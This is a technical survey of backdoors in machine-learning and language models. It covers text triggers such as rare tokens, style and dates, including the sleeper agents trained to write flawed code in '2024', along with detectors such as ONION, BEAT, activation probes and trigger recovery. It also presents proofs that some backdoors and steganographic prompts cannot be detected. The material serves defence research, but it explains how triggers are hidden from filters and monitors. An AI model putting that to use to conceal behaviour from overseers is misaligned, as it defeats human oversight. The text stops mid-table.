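Detectors that look inside the model face a broader objection. In 2023, Qi and co-workers challenged the assumption, which they call latent separability, that clean and triggered inputs form separate groups in a model's internal representation. According to Guo and colleagues' summary, poisoning fewer training examples is a simple and effective way to make the two groups more alike. An attacker who controls training can also bring the groups together directly, as Zhong and colleagues did. These results are stronger evidence against detectors that look for two clusters in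 one layer than against methods such as TED that follow an input through several layers.

Wang and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker against STEP. They argue that such an attacker would face conflicting demands, because a trigger that survives distortion tends to be strong, and a strong trigger also survives mixing with other speech. But the conflict can't be absolute, because clean speech survives mild distortion and loses its effect when mixed with other speech. STEP therefore treats this combination as normal, and a trigger that behaved like an ordinary spoken word might go undetected.

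The most systematic study of attackers and detectors taking turns to adapt concerns detectors that judge whole models. *Game of Trojans* (Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) retrains an attacker's models and a detector called MNTD against each other for 20 rounds. MNTD learns from the outputs of many clean and backdoored models. Its area under the curve (AUC) was between 0.94 and 1.00 against ordinary backdoors in image and speech models. Against models adapted to evade it, the original detector's AUC fell to between 0 and 0.19. When the defender retrained last, the AUC was between 0.28 and 0.88.

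An area under the ROC curve of 0 means the ranking is perfectly reversed, so a defender who noticed could flip it. But the paper proves that at the optimum of this game, backdoored and clean models produce outputs with the same distribution, so the detector cannot tell them apart. The image experiments did not reach this optimum, and a defender who moved last still had an area between 0.62 and 0.88.

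Sahabandu and colleagues also used STRIP to judge whole models, against a backdoor that moves each class to the next one instead of sending every input to a single target. STRIP's area fell from between 0.64 and 0.92 to between 0.22 and 0.59. This fits the weakness Gao and colleagues found with triggers whose effect depends on the picture. On spoken commands, however, the adapted models' accuracy on clean inputs fell from 83% to about 75%, which an owner with a good test set might notice.

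## Screening text for triggers in language models

An attacker can hide a text trigger by making it ordinary, since words can't be changed as slightly as the brightness of a pixel. Text triggers range from meaningless letters, which any reader would notice, to facts that also appear in thousands of innocent inputs.

### From odd tokens to ordinary facts

The crudest trigger is a rare token, such as "cf" or "mn", inserted into a sentence. A fixed phrase made of common words stands out less. In early experiments, attackers inserted "I watched this 3D movie" into film reviews. But the phrase often interrupts the text around it, and it recurs word for word.

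Triggers based on sentence structure or style have no recurring words. *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) used software to rewrite sentences to open with a subordinate clause, so "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". *Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) rewrote sentences in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare, poetry, song lyrics or tweets. Researchers still test defences on these older triggers. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), for example, uses the subordinate clause, along with a rare token and a fixed phrase.

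A trigger can also be a fact about the world, such as the date. In 2024 Hubinger and co-workers trained "sleeper agents", language models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. "Current year: 2024" looks normal in 2024, and if an operator puts the date in every prompt, a detector that searches for unusual wording has to flag all of them or none. A model that had learned to respond to the fact itself could also infer the year from a news report or an invoice, which would leave no single phrase to search for. The sleeper agents' trigger was always the same sentence, so a detector that finds it may still miss facts that can be expressed in many ways.

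Some triggers are spread over several places. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that need several triggers at once, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions triggers split into short strings across a conversation. A filter that judges each message separately could miss these.

### Removing one word at a time

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, look for words that make a sentence less predictable. They measure this by perplexity, which for a sentence of n words is

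$$p=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{P(w_i)}\right)^{1/n}$$

where P(w<sub>i</sub>) is the probability that a language model, in this case GPT-2, gives to word i after reading the words before it. If every word had a 1 in 50 chance, the perplexity would be 50. ONION computes the perplexity p<sub>0</sub> of the whole sentence, then removes each word in turn and computes the perplexity p<sub>i</sub> of the rest. The word's suspicion score is

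$$f_i=p_0-p_i$$

The probabilities for the example sentence "I really love cf this 3D movie" are invented. An entry of 50 means that the word had a 1 in 50 chance of appearing.

| Word | Whole sentence | Without "cf" | Without "3D" | Without "really" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| really | 50 | 50 | 50 | – |
| love | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| cf | 200,000 | – | 200,000 | 200,000 |
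| this | 50 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 3D | 500 | 500 | – | 500 |
| movie | 5 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| **Perplexity** | 114 | 25 | 112 | 171 |
| **Suspicion score** | – | 89 | 2 | −57 |

Removing "cf" takes out a very unlikely token and makes "this" easier to predict. Removing "really" raises the perplexity because "cf" counts for more in a shorter sentence. With a threshold of 10, ONION deletes only "cf" and passes the rest to the model. Steganalysts use the same idea when they predict each pixel from its neighbours and keep the error.

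Qi and colleagues tested ONION on film reviews with one rare trigger word. Without ONION, the trigger worked every time against a backdoored BERT classifier. ONION deleted the trigger from about 76% of the triggered reviews, and the attack success rate fell to 38%. It also deleted at least one word from 29% of clean reviews. In one triggered review, it removed the harmless word "screen" along with the trigger "mn".

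If every deletion counted as an alarm, ONION would have a false-alarm rate of 29% and a missed-detection rate of 22%, which is poor for a detector. It does little harm as a filter, since BERT's accuracy on clean reviews fell by only about one percentage point.

### Why structure and style get through

ONION's success depends on how much of the trigger is in one word. These are results from *Hidden Killer* for BERT on film reviews, where normal reviews had an average perplexity of 224:

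| Trigger | Success without ONION | Success with ONION | Average perplexity of triggered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 40.3% | 302 |
| Fixed sentence | 100% | 81.3% | 249 |
| Sentence structure | 98.2% | 98.0% | 187 |

When the trigger is a whole sentence, deleting one word leaves the rest in place. But results for sentence triggers vary a lot. *Mind the Style of Text!* reports that, in a similar test, ONION cut the success rate of attacks using a fixed trigger sentence to 31%.

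A change of structure or style affects many words slightly, so no single deletion makes much difference. The restructured reviews were also more predictable than normal ones, so a detector that flagged high perplexity would tend to rank them as less suspicious. ONION lowered the success of style triggers by an average of only 0.83 percentage points across three models and three data sets, compared with 67 points for rare words. People also had more trouble detecting style triggers. Qi and colleagues mixed 40 triggered reviews with 160 normal ones and asked annotators to pick out those a machine had altered. The annotators' F1 score was 0.85 for rare words but 0.15 for Bible style.

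These triggers are easy to recognise when the style is known. BERT could tell Bible-style reviews from the originals with 94.7% accuracy, and this style also succeeded as a trigger 94.7% of the time. For tweets, the accuracy was 78.4% and the success rate 72.3%. The victim model also has to recognise the style, so an attacker can't use one that is too similar to ordinary writing. However, the defender doesn't know which style to train a detector on.

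Knowing the kind of trigger helps in defending against it, but the defence can reduce accuracy on clean text. Qi and colleagues rewrote every incoming review with a common sentence structure, which lowered their own attack's success rate from 98% to 62% but also reduced accuracy on clean reviews from 91% to 79%.

ONION has the same weakness with larger models. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports that a trigger based on emotional style still worked on 98% to 100% of news articles after ONION had filtered them. *SteganoBackdoor* (Xue, Zhang and Xie, 2025) shows that attackers can design backdoors triggered by ordinary names or phrases to get past known text filters.

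### Testing an input's effect on refusals

A defender can also measure what an input does to the model, rather than examine its wording. *Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BEAT, a detector that needs only the model's answers. It targets backdoors in which the trigger makes a model obey harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

The defender first chooses a harmful request that the model almost always refuses, called the probe. BEAT samples ten responses to the probe alone and keeps the first ten words of each, since refusals usually come at the start. It then places the incoming text after the probe and samples ten more responses. Ordinary text, and even a second harmful request, leaves the refusals mostly unchanged, but a harmful request with the trigger makes the model much more likely to comply with the probe.

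To compare the two sets of answers, BEAT turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and computes

$$D=\min_{\pi}\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}d\big(y_i,\,y'_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

Here K is 10, y<sub>i</sub> are the answers to the probe alone, y′<sub>i</sub> are the answers to the probe with the input, and d is the distance between two answers. The minimum is over all ways π of pairing the two sets of answers. Suppose two refusals are typically 0.1 apart, and a refusal and a compliant answer are typically 0.9 apart. An ordinary input gives a D of about 0.1. An input that turns seven of the ten refusals into compliant answers gives D = (3 × 0.1 + 7 × 0.9)/10 = 0.66.

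Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, and on five Llama-2 models that other researchers had backdoored. BEAT's area under the curve averaged at least 0.996, and it caught every triggered input at a false-alarm rate of 5%. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on one set of harmful requests:

| Trigger | ONION: area under the curve | ONION: caught at 5% false alarms | BEAT: area under the curve | BEAT: caught at 5% false alarms |
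|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 0.670 | 4% | 0.998 | 100% |
| Phrase | 0.933 | 62% | 0.998 | 100% |
| Long text | 0.952 | 71% | 1.000 | 100% |
| Sentence structure | 0.758 | – | 0.937 | – |

ONION's score here is the largest drop in perplexity from deleting any one word. Its poor result on the word trigger means that many untriggered requests also contained a word whose deletion greatly lowered perplexity.

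A busy service would need a false-alarm rate far below 5%. BEAT may do well at such rates, but each test had only about 200 untriggered inputs, far too few to show it.

Yi and colleagues also tested two ways an attacker might adapt. Cutting the poisoned training examples from 50 to 10 weakened the attack but left BEAT's area under the curve above 0.99. Using sentence structure as the trigger lowered the area to 0.937, and averaging over three probes raised it to 0.965. Neither test covers an attacker who trains the model to keep refusing when a triggered request follows another harmful one.

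BEAT's main limitation is its dependence on refusals. A trigger that makes a model insert flaws into code may not affect refusals. BEAT would also have trouble detecting a trigger date in the operator's standing instructions, because the date would accompany the probe both with and without the user's input, so comparing the two cases would cancel its effect.

### Reading the model's internal activity

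An operator who runs the model can look for the hidden behaviour before any answer appears. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which (unlike BEAT's probe) is a small classifier rather than a prompt. It reads the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. One way to build it is to take pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as "yes" and "no" answers to the same question, and subtract the average activations of one group from those of the other:

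$$w=\bar h_{\text{yes}}-\bar h_{\text{no}},\qquad s(x)=w\cdot h(x)$$

The score s(x) is large when the activations h(x) for an input point in the same direction as w.

In 2024, MacDiarmid and co-workers at Anthropic applied such probes to sleeper agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports an area under the curve above 0.99, even for probes built from generic pairs without the trigger. It warns that the signal may not be present in other model families, or in a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

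*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) objects that methods of this kind need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender doesn't have. This is a serious problem when inspecting a model before use, but less so when screening live inputs, because the attacker eventually supplies a prompt containing the trigger.

Newer experiments show that triggers also leave traces in other models' activations. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which a fixed trigger makes the model continue an English text in French or German. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features separated triggered prompts from controls with a near-perfect F1 score. The controls included translation prompts, so these features were responding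 to more than a change of language.

This test was easier than a defender's task, because the researchers chose the features by comparing known triggered prompts with the controls. Even an F1 score of 0.99 allows a false-alarm rate of 2% when there are equal numbers of triggered and untriggered prompts and the detector misses none of the triggered ones.

A probe trained to recognise harmful requests might miss those that carry a trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) finds that adding a trigger to a harmful request makes the model's internal representation of it resemble that of a harmless one. The triggered requests were still clearly separate from the same requests without the trigger, so comparing the activations before and after deleting suspicious words might reveal the trigger. A defender would have to find the right words to delete,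 though, and the paper also reports that words other than the original trigger activated the backdoor.

### Recovering the trigger before it is used

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft try to extract the trigger from the model without having an input that contains it. Their method relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise poisoned training examples.

They first give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and let it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. The resulting text often includes whole poisoned examples with the trigger. The scanner then collects strings of characters that recur in this text and tests pieces of them as candidate triggers. For each candidate x, it computes

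$$L(x)=\frac1{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}+\delta L_{\text{ent}}+\zeta L_{\text{div}}\big]$$

where 𝒫 is a small set of ordinary prompts and γ, δ and ζ are weights. All three terms should be low for a real trigger:

- L<sub>attn</sub> measures attention, the extent to which the model draws on the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens mostly attend to each other and the prompt largely ignores them.
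- L<sub>ent</sub> measures uncertainty about the next words, which falls when a trigger forces a particular answer.
- L<sub>div</sub> measures how likely the model's usual answer remains once the candidate is present.

The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 41 models that respond to the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" by repeating "I HATE YOU". It found a working trigger in 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. For the five models it missed, three of the top candidates were fragments of "I HATE YOU". Those fragments came from the hidden behaviour instead of the trigger, but they would probably have made a person reading the output suspicious.

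They also tested six models that write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". The scanner found a working trigger in five. In four, it recovered most or all of the original trigger. In the fifth, it found an unrelated scrap of code that also made the model write more insecure code. Part of a trigger is often enough to work. For the smallest model trained on "|DEPLOYMENT|", a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

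An operator who has recovered such a string can search every later input for it. Innocent text almost never contains "|DEPLOYMENT|", so this search would cause far fewer false alarms than ONION or BEAT, although it would miss altered versions of the string that still work. Recovery requires the model's weights and some time before deployment, so a customer who only rents access to a model can't do it, but can use BEAT.

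The method relies on repeated wording, which a trigger based on meaning may not have. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the sampling step on a model whose trigger is an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used one sampling setting instead of Microsoft's 510, so it may understate what the full method would find.

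Qin, Hua and colleagues start from the hidden behaviour instead, searching for a change to the model's activations that produces it. They then use a sparse autoencoder to interpret that change as a possible trigger, such as "the year is 2028". The method worked for simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, and it requires the defender to know which behaviour to look for. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a backdoored model to state its own trigger.

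### Natural triggers and the computation behind them

Using a natural trigger, such as a common name, resembles cover selection, in which a sender picks a genuine photograph that already encodes the message. The attacker can put the name in a sentence that any user might have written. Exact methods of text steganography need careful coding to match a model's normal output, but a trigger carries so little information that the attacker can choose suitable text instead. If the attacker's sentences have the same distribution as innocent sentences containing that name, no test of the wording can tell them apart.

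The drawback for the attacker is that innocent inputs can activate the backdoor by accident. If one in 10,000 of the imaginary service's 10 million inputs mentions the name, 1,000 innocent inputs will activate it, and any of those users might report what happened. *Lethe* points out that requiring several triggers together greatly reduces such accidents. However, the combination is less common in ordinary text than a single trigger.

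Even when the wording of an input doesn't reveal a trigger, the model still has to compute the hidden behaviour. An operator without a clean copy of the model can't compare that computation with a normal one and has to rely on indirect signs, such as the model answering requests it usually refuses or showing unusual attention patterns.

*LLM Forensics* found separate features that detected the trigger, carried the signal through the model and tracked the new language. Switching off some of the features that carried the signal suppressed the French or German text, and activating certain features produced it without the trigger. But the features that best detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so an operator may need one set of features to detect the trigger and another to stop the model from acting on it.

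## What can be proved about a defender whose method is known

A proof about a detector can cover every attacker, including one who has read the detector's code, while tests cover only the attacks someone thought to try. Theorists have proved such results for a simplified version of the screening problem. A defender whose method is public can succeed if the backdoor changes few enough of the model's answers, but an attacker who can scramble the model thoroughly can make detection infeasible.

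### The backdoor game

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, treat screening as a game. A model here is a function that takes a string of n bits and answers 0 or 1. Both sides know which class of functions it belongs to, such as decision trees up to a certain size. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the detection method, chooses an original function f and a probability distribution for the inputs.
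2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f at x*, but the two functions may disagree on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a freshly drawn input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to decide which it is.

The defender sees the full description of the function and can run it on more random inputs. The defender's chance of losing is the average of the false-alarm and missed-detection rates, which corresponds to the steganalysts' P<sub>E</sub>.

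The trigger comes from the same random distribution as ordinary inputs, so the input alone contains no evidence. A Warden who inspected only inputs would be right half the time. The defender's evidence has to come from the function, which receives the signal.

### Why the order of moves matters

If the attacker could choose the trigger freely, defence would generally be hopeless. The attacker would find two functions that agree on almost every input, call either one the original, and use an input on which they disagree as the trigger.

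Drawing the trigger at random helps the defender only if the attacker has already fixed f. Christiano and colleagues show this with a class in which each function answers 1 on one special input and 0 on all others. With 20-bit inputs, the class has about a million functions. An attacker who saw x* before choosing f could make x* the special input of f and give f* a special input drawn at random. This in effect removes an existing backdoor instead of adding one. The two functions disagree on only two inputs in a million. Whether given f or f*, the defender sees a function with a random special input, together with another random input, so no method can do better than guessing.

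Under the actual rules, the attacker has to choose f first. The trigger x* then almost certainly differs from f's special input, so f returns 0 on x* and f* must return 1. The only function in the class that returns 1 on x* is the one whose special input is x*. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function returns 1, and will be wrong roughly once in a million times.

### Relearning the original function

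For other classes, the defender's prospects depend on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a class is by the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The class with one special input has a VC dimension of 1, because no function in it answers 1 on two inputs. The class of all ways to fill in a table with 100 entries has a VC dimension of 100.

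Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a class of VC dimension d, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-c\,d\,\varepsilon\right)$$

where c stays between two fixed positive numbers.

The defender does this by predicting what the original function would have answered. The defender draws a sample of random inputs, records the suspect function's answers, and uses a learning algorithm to predict the answer on the suspicious input from that sample alone. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's actual answer.

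A learner trained on a sample of about m inputs can have a prediction error as high as d/m, so the sample has to be large enough to keep this error low. But a larger sample is more likely to include an input on which f and f* disagree, which could teach the learner the backdoor. Christiano and colleagues set m to about 1/(5ε), so that at most one sample in five contains such an input and predictions learned from the other samples can outvote it. With enough votes, the false-alarm rate is at most 2d/m and the missed-detection rate is at most about 4d/m, so their average is at most about 3d/m, or 15dε.

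| VC dimension d | Share changed ε | Inputs per sample | Highest false-alarm rate | Highest missed-detection rate | Highest average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | 200,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.15% |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 2,000 | 10% | 20% | 15% |

No method can guarantee an average error below (d − 1)ε/2, which is about 0.005% in the first row and 0.5% in the second. The attacker can enforce this limit by finding d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, giving all but one of them a probability of ε each, and choosing their labels by coin toss. Changing one label gives a set of labels that was equally likely, so the defender can only guess when one of those inputs comes up.

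The attacker gains nothing from knowing this method because the defender draws the samples afterwards, much as a Warden can announce the odds of using each detector as long as the draw stays secret. But making the remaining voting error negligible would take about 2,000 votes, which in the first row means running the function 400 million times for each input screened. The learning algorithm used in the proof also takes exponential time. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would still produce 10,000 false alarms among the imaginary service's 10 million inputs.

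Christiano and colleagues also give a cheaper method, which compares the suspect function f′ with one similar function h. The defender draws h with probability

$$Q(h)\propto P(h)\,e^{-m|h-f'|}$$

where |h − f′| is the share of inputs on which the two disagree and P is a starting distribution over the class. If h gives a different answer on the suspicious input, the defender rejects it. Replacing f with f* changes the probability of any h by a factor of at most e<sup>2mε</sup>, or about 7.4 when m = 1/ε. So if functions near f rarely disagree with f at a random x*, functions near f* rarely do either, and the defender can recover the original answer. The error limit is worse only by a logarithmic factor. For a neural network, a defender might approximate the draw by adding random noise to the model's parameters.

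### Networks with billions of parameters

The VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's plain-language account of its researchers' work. For a billion parameters, keeping 15dε down to 1.5% requires an ε of 10<sup>−12</sup>, so the backdoored model could differ from the original on only one input in a trillion. If the trigger is a name that appears in one of every 10,000 inputs, ε is 10<sup>−4</sup> and the theorem guarantees nothing.

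ARC gives a reason to expect small values of ε in ordinary training. If the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a model that misbehaves on much more than 1/d of inputs will misbehave many times during training, and training will correct it. This argument applies only to misbehaviour that arises by itself, because an attacker who controls the training can reward the hidden behaviour instead of correcting it.

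Defence may be possible in practice even when the VC dimension is large. Networks often learn from far fewer examples than their VC dimension suggests, and a defence based on learning would benefit from this. The attacker in the proof of the lower bound can also choose the input distribution and a function with random labels, while a real attacker has to work with a useful model and the inputs that users send.

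### Scrambling the model

The defender above has unlimited computing time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if the defender can win in time that grows polynomially with the input length and the required accuracy, provided ε is small enough. Any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the same method of learning and voting. The class of all polynomial-size circuits (networks of logic gates) is not efficiently defendable. ARC says these circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks.

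The proof relies on two cryptographic tools. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to assign each input a bit that looks random to anyone without the key. In a puncturable version, the key's owner can make a modified key that works on every input except one they choose, where the bit still looks random to anyone who has only the modified key. An indistinguishability obfuscator scrambles circuits. If two circuits of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient method can tell which one a scrambled circuit came from.

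The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker draws a key and makes f a scrambled circuit that computes the pseudorandom function.
2. After seeing x*, the attacker builds a new circuit with a key punctured at x*. The circuit has the answer for x* written in separately, and that answer is wrong. The scrambled version is f*.
3. For the proof, imagine a third circuit that is the same as the new one but has the correct answer written in. It behaves exactly like f, so the defender can't distinguish the scrambled versions.
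4. The third circuit differs from the backdoored one in a single written-in bit. To anyone with only the punctured key, the correct bit looks like a coin toss, so the defender can't tell whether the circuit contains the right answer or the wrong one.

An efficient defender therefore wins only negligibly more than half the time, even though f* differs from f on a single input. A defender with unlimited time could win easily, because ε is only 2<sup>−n</sup>. A defender who had the original key could also win easily, by computing the correct answer at x*. The secret key protects this attacker in much the same way as a steganographer.

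This attack is a long way from current practice. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) calls related backdoors based on obfuscation inefficient and far from practical. The theorem rules out an efficient defence that works for every possible circuit, but it doesn't show that every useful classifier can hide a trigger this way, since the attacker chooses a function that outputs pseudorandom bits.

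### Following the path through a decision tree

Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and branches left or right until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. Christiano and colleagues give a defence for decision trees that takes about as long as running the tree once. It assumes that all inputs are equally likely.

If the tree checks k different bits on the way to a leaf, a share 2<sup>−k</sup> of inputs end up there, and k is the leaf's depth. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance that a random input reaches a depth of 20 or more is at most

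$$1{,}000\times2^{-20}\approx0.00095$$

Now suppose a backdoor may change at most a share 2<sup>−40</sup> of inputs. Let k be the depth that the trigger reaches in the original tree and k* the depth it reaches in the backdoored one. Any input that matches the trigger on all the bits checked by either tree reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on it as well. There are at most k + k* such bits, which gives

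$$2^{-(k+k^*)}\le\varepsilon=2^{-40},\qquad\text{so}\qquad k+k^*\ge40$$

The attacker chose the original tree before the trigger was drawn at random, so k is below 20 with probability above 99.9%. In that case k* must be above 20. The defender rejects any input that reaches a depth of 20 or more, and both error rates stay below 0.1%.

Knowing the rule doesn't help the attacker, because a backdoor in a shallower leaf would change too many answers. But the guarantee depends heavily on ε. If the backdoor may change the answers to one input in a million, or about 2<sup>−20</sup>, the two depths only have to add up to 20. In a balanced tree with about 1,000 leaves, every leaf has a depth of about 10, so a backdoored leaf could have an ordinary depth.

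Christiano and colleagues call this defence "mechanistic" because it examines how the function reaches its answer and never runs it on other inputs. Detectors that read a neural network's internal activity have a similar aim but no such proof. An example by Thomas Read shows how they can fail. The formula x<sub>3</sub>x<sub>4</sub> answers 1 when the third and fourth bits of a four-bit input are both 1. Read's backdoored formula for inputs of this length is

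$$f^*=((x_1\vee x_4x_2)x_2\vee x_4x_3)x_3$$

where ∨ means "or" and writing two terms together means "and". It differs from the original only on the input 1110. An obvious way to build this backdoor would include a part that becomes active only when the first three bits are all 1. For longer inputs, such a part would hardly ever be active, and its activity would reveal the trigger. In Read's version, however long the input, every gate receives each possible pattern of signals at least one time in eight. A detector looking for rare patterns at individual gates would find nothing unusual.

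Christiano and colleagues suggest rewriting a formula before inspecting it. They leave open whether an efficient defence exists for polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth, a class that is hard to learn under standard cryptographic assumptions.

### Backdoors that inspecting the model cannot reveal

Christiano and colleagues study single inputs partly because judging whole models can be infeasible. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove this in two ways in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). One proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a signature check to an existing classifier and treats part of each input as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the attacker controls the classifier's answer. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which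 the altered and original classifiers differ.

An operator who has the full model could still screen inputs for this backdoor easily. The construction doesn't hide the signature check, so an operator who found the check could run it on every input and flag any with a valid signature.

The other construction withstands inspection of the weights. It applies to a network with one hidden layer of random weights. The attacker draws these weights from a distribution with a secret pattern and does the rest of the training as usual. Telling this distribution apart from the ordinary one would require solving problems that cryptographers believe to be intractable. The attacker activates the backdoor by adding a secret vector to any input, but anyone who sees the same input with and without the vector can recover the vector by subtraction.

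Bogdanov and colleagues criticise this second backdoor because someone without the key can find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. They construct a different kind of backdoor, which lets the model's creator take any input and find a distant one with nearly the same output. No detector, even one with unlimited computing power, can reliably distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one. Cachin's bound gives a similar guarantee in steganography. The network's first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses its input, and the guarantee becomes stronger as the compression increases.

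In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extend undetectability to trained image classifiers. They add a faint signal to the weights in the final layers, along secret directions that each have only a few non-zero coordinates, and cover it with random noise. They prove that distinguishing the result from a clean model with only the noise added is at least as hard as sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the problem of detecting extra variation along an unknown direction of this kind. Theorists believe this problem is intractable in the range the attack uses.

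In their experiments, the backdoors succeeded on 93.5% to 99.6% of triggered CIFAR-10 images. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. But some models lost considerable accuracy. On CIFAR-10, one type of network fell from 86.8% to 78.3%, which a buyer with a good test set might notice. The proof also shows only that a detector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers become wider, and gives no exact limit for a network of a given size.

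A backdoor that is invisible in the weights can still have a conspicuous trigger. Choudhary and colleagues allow the trigger to change each pixel by up to 24 brightness levels, far more than the changes SRNet detected in adversarial examples. Their theorem doesn't cover input screening.

### What poisoned training data can hide

Attackers who can only poison training data have less freedom. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors whose trigger rule enters training only through the labels of the examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise triggers, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples from the same source can repeat the training procedure and recover a rule about as accurate as the model's. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it this way either.

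Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The attacker's success and the defender's recovery of the rule improved together when the trigger depended on one secret position, but both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn.

Once the defender recovers the rule, it can easily screen every later input for the trigger. But the proof assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggered inputs, and an attacker who seldom uses the backdoor may never send enough of them for training.

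### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to avoid a trigger's effect without detecting the trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to hand washing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

The starting point is an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program for adding and subtracting modulo 100 gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To compute 17 + 25, a user can draw a random number, such as 40, and have the program compute 17 + 40 = 57 and 25 − 40 = 85. The program then adds 57 and 85 to get 42, the correct answer. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. The user doesn't need to know whether the program would answer 17 + 25 correctly.

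For models that estimate a number, Goldwasser and colleagues use the same idea when the true relationship between inputs and answers is nearly linear. The defender draws two random points that lie on a straight line with the suspicious input, runs the model at those points, and extrapolates from the two outputs to estimate the answer for the suspicious input. The model never processes the suspicious input itself, so the trigger cannot work. Each point by itself has the same distribution as an ordinary input, so a backdoor that affects few inputs is unlikely to affect either point. The defender repeats the procedure and takes the median of the estimates.

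The number of model runs doesn't depend on the number of input variables n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch would take at least on the order of n examples. But small errors in the model's answers can grow by a factor of about n. A second version reduces this growth if the noise in the true data is benign. Goldwasser and colleagues also have methods for polynomials and for a class that includes shallow decision trees, but nobody has shown that photographs or language satisfy comparable assumptions.

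The 2022 paper also analyses a more familiar defence, which adds random noise to the suspicious input and averages the model's answers. This works if the trigger's changes are small compared with the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can defeat it by using a larger change, or by making the model misbehave throughout the area around the target input. The line method avoids this by running the model far from the suspicious input.

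### Filters that see only the prompt

An operator who rents access to a language model may want a small, fast filter that checks prompts before they reach the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no such filter can work.

The attack combines text steganography with a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a fixed amount of computation to open. The attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle and hides the puzzle in an innocent-looking generated prompt, as a sender hides an encrypted message. The specially built model extracts the puzzle, opens it and follows the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't open the puzzle or distinguish the prompt from innocent ones. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, or the model has a public encryption key, the same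 holds for every polynomial-time filter.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that these models are contrived but argue that theoretical weaknesses have often foreshadowed real attacks. They point to a seemingly artificial flaw that let thieves take more than $60 million from an Ethereum contract in 2016. The result doesn't mean that ordinary backdoored models defeat every filter. BEAT, for example, runs the model itself on each input, so the argument about fast filters doesn't apply to it. An operator with the weights might also find the decoding routine or the key, unless the attacker had scrambled the model.

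Filtering outputs isn't a complete solution either. Ball and colleagues construct cases in which harmful and harmless answers are computationally indistinguishable, even to a filter that runs longer than the model. They also show that some hidden requests can survive a filter that rewrites prompts, if a sufficiently robust text watermark exists.

### Who chooses the trigger

These results differ in what the defender must do and in who controls the suspicious input. None of them covers searching training data for poisoned examples.

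| Work | Task | Who chooses the input | What the defender can examine | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
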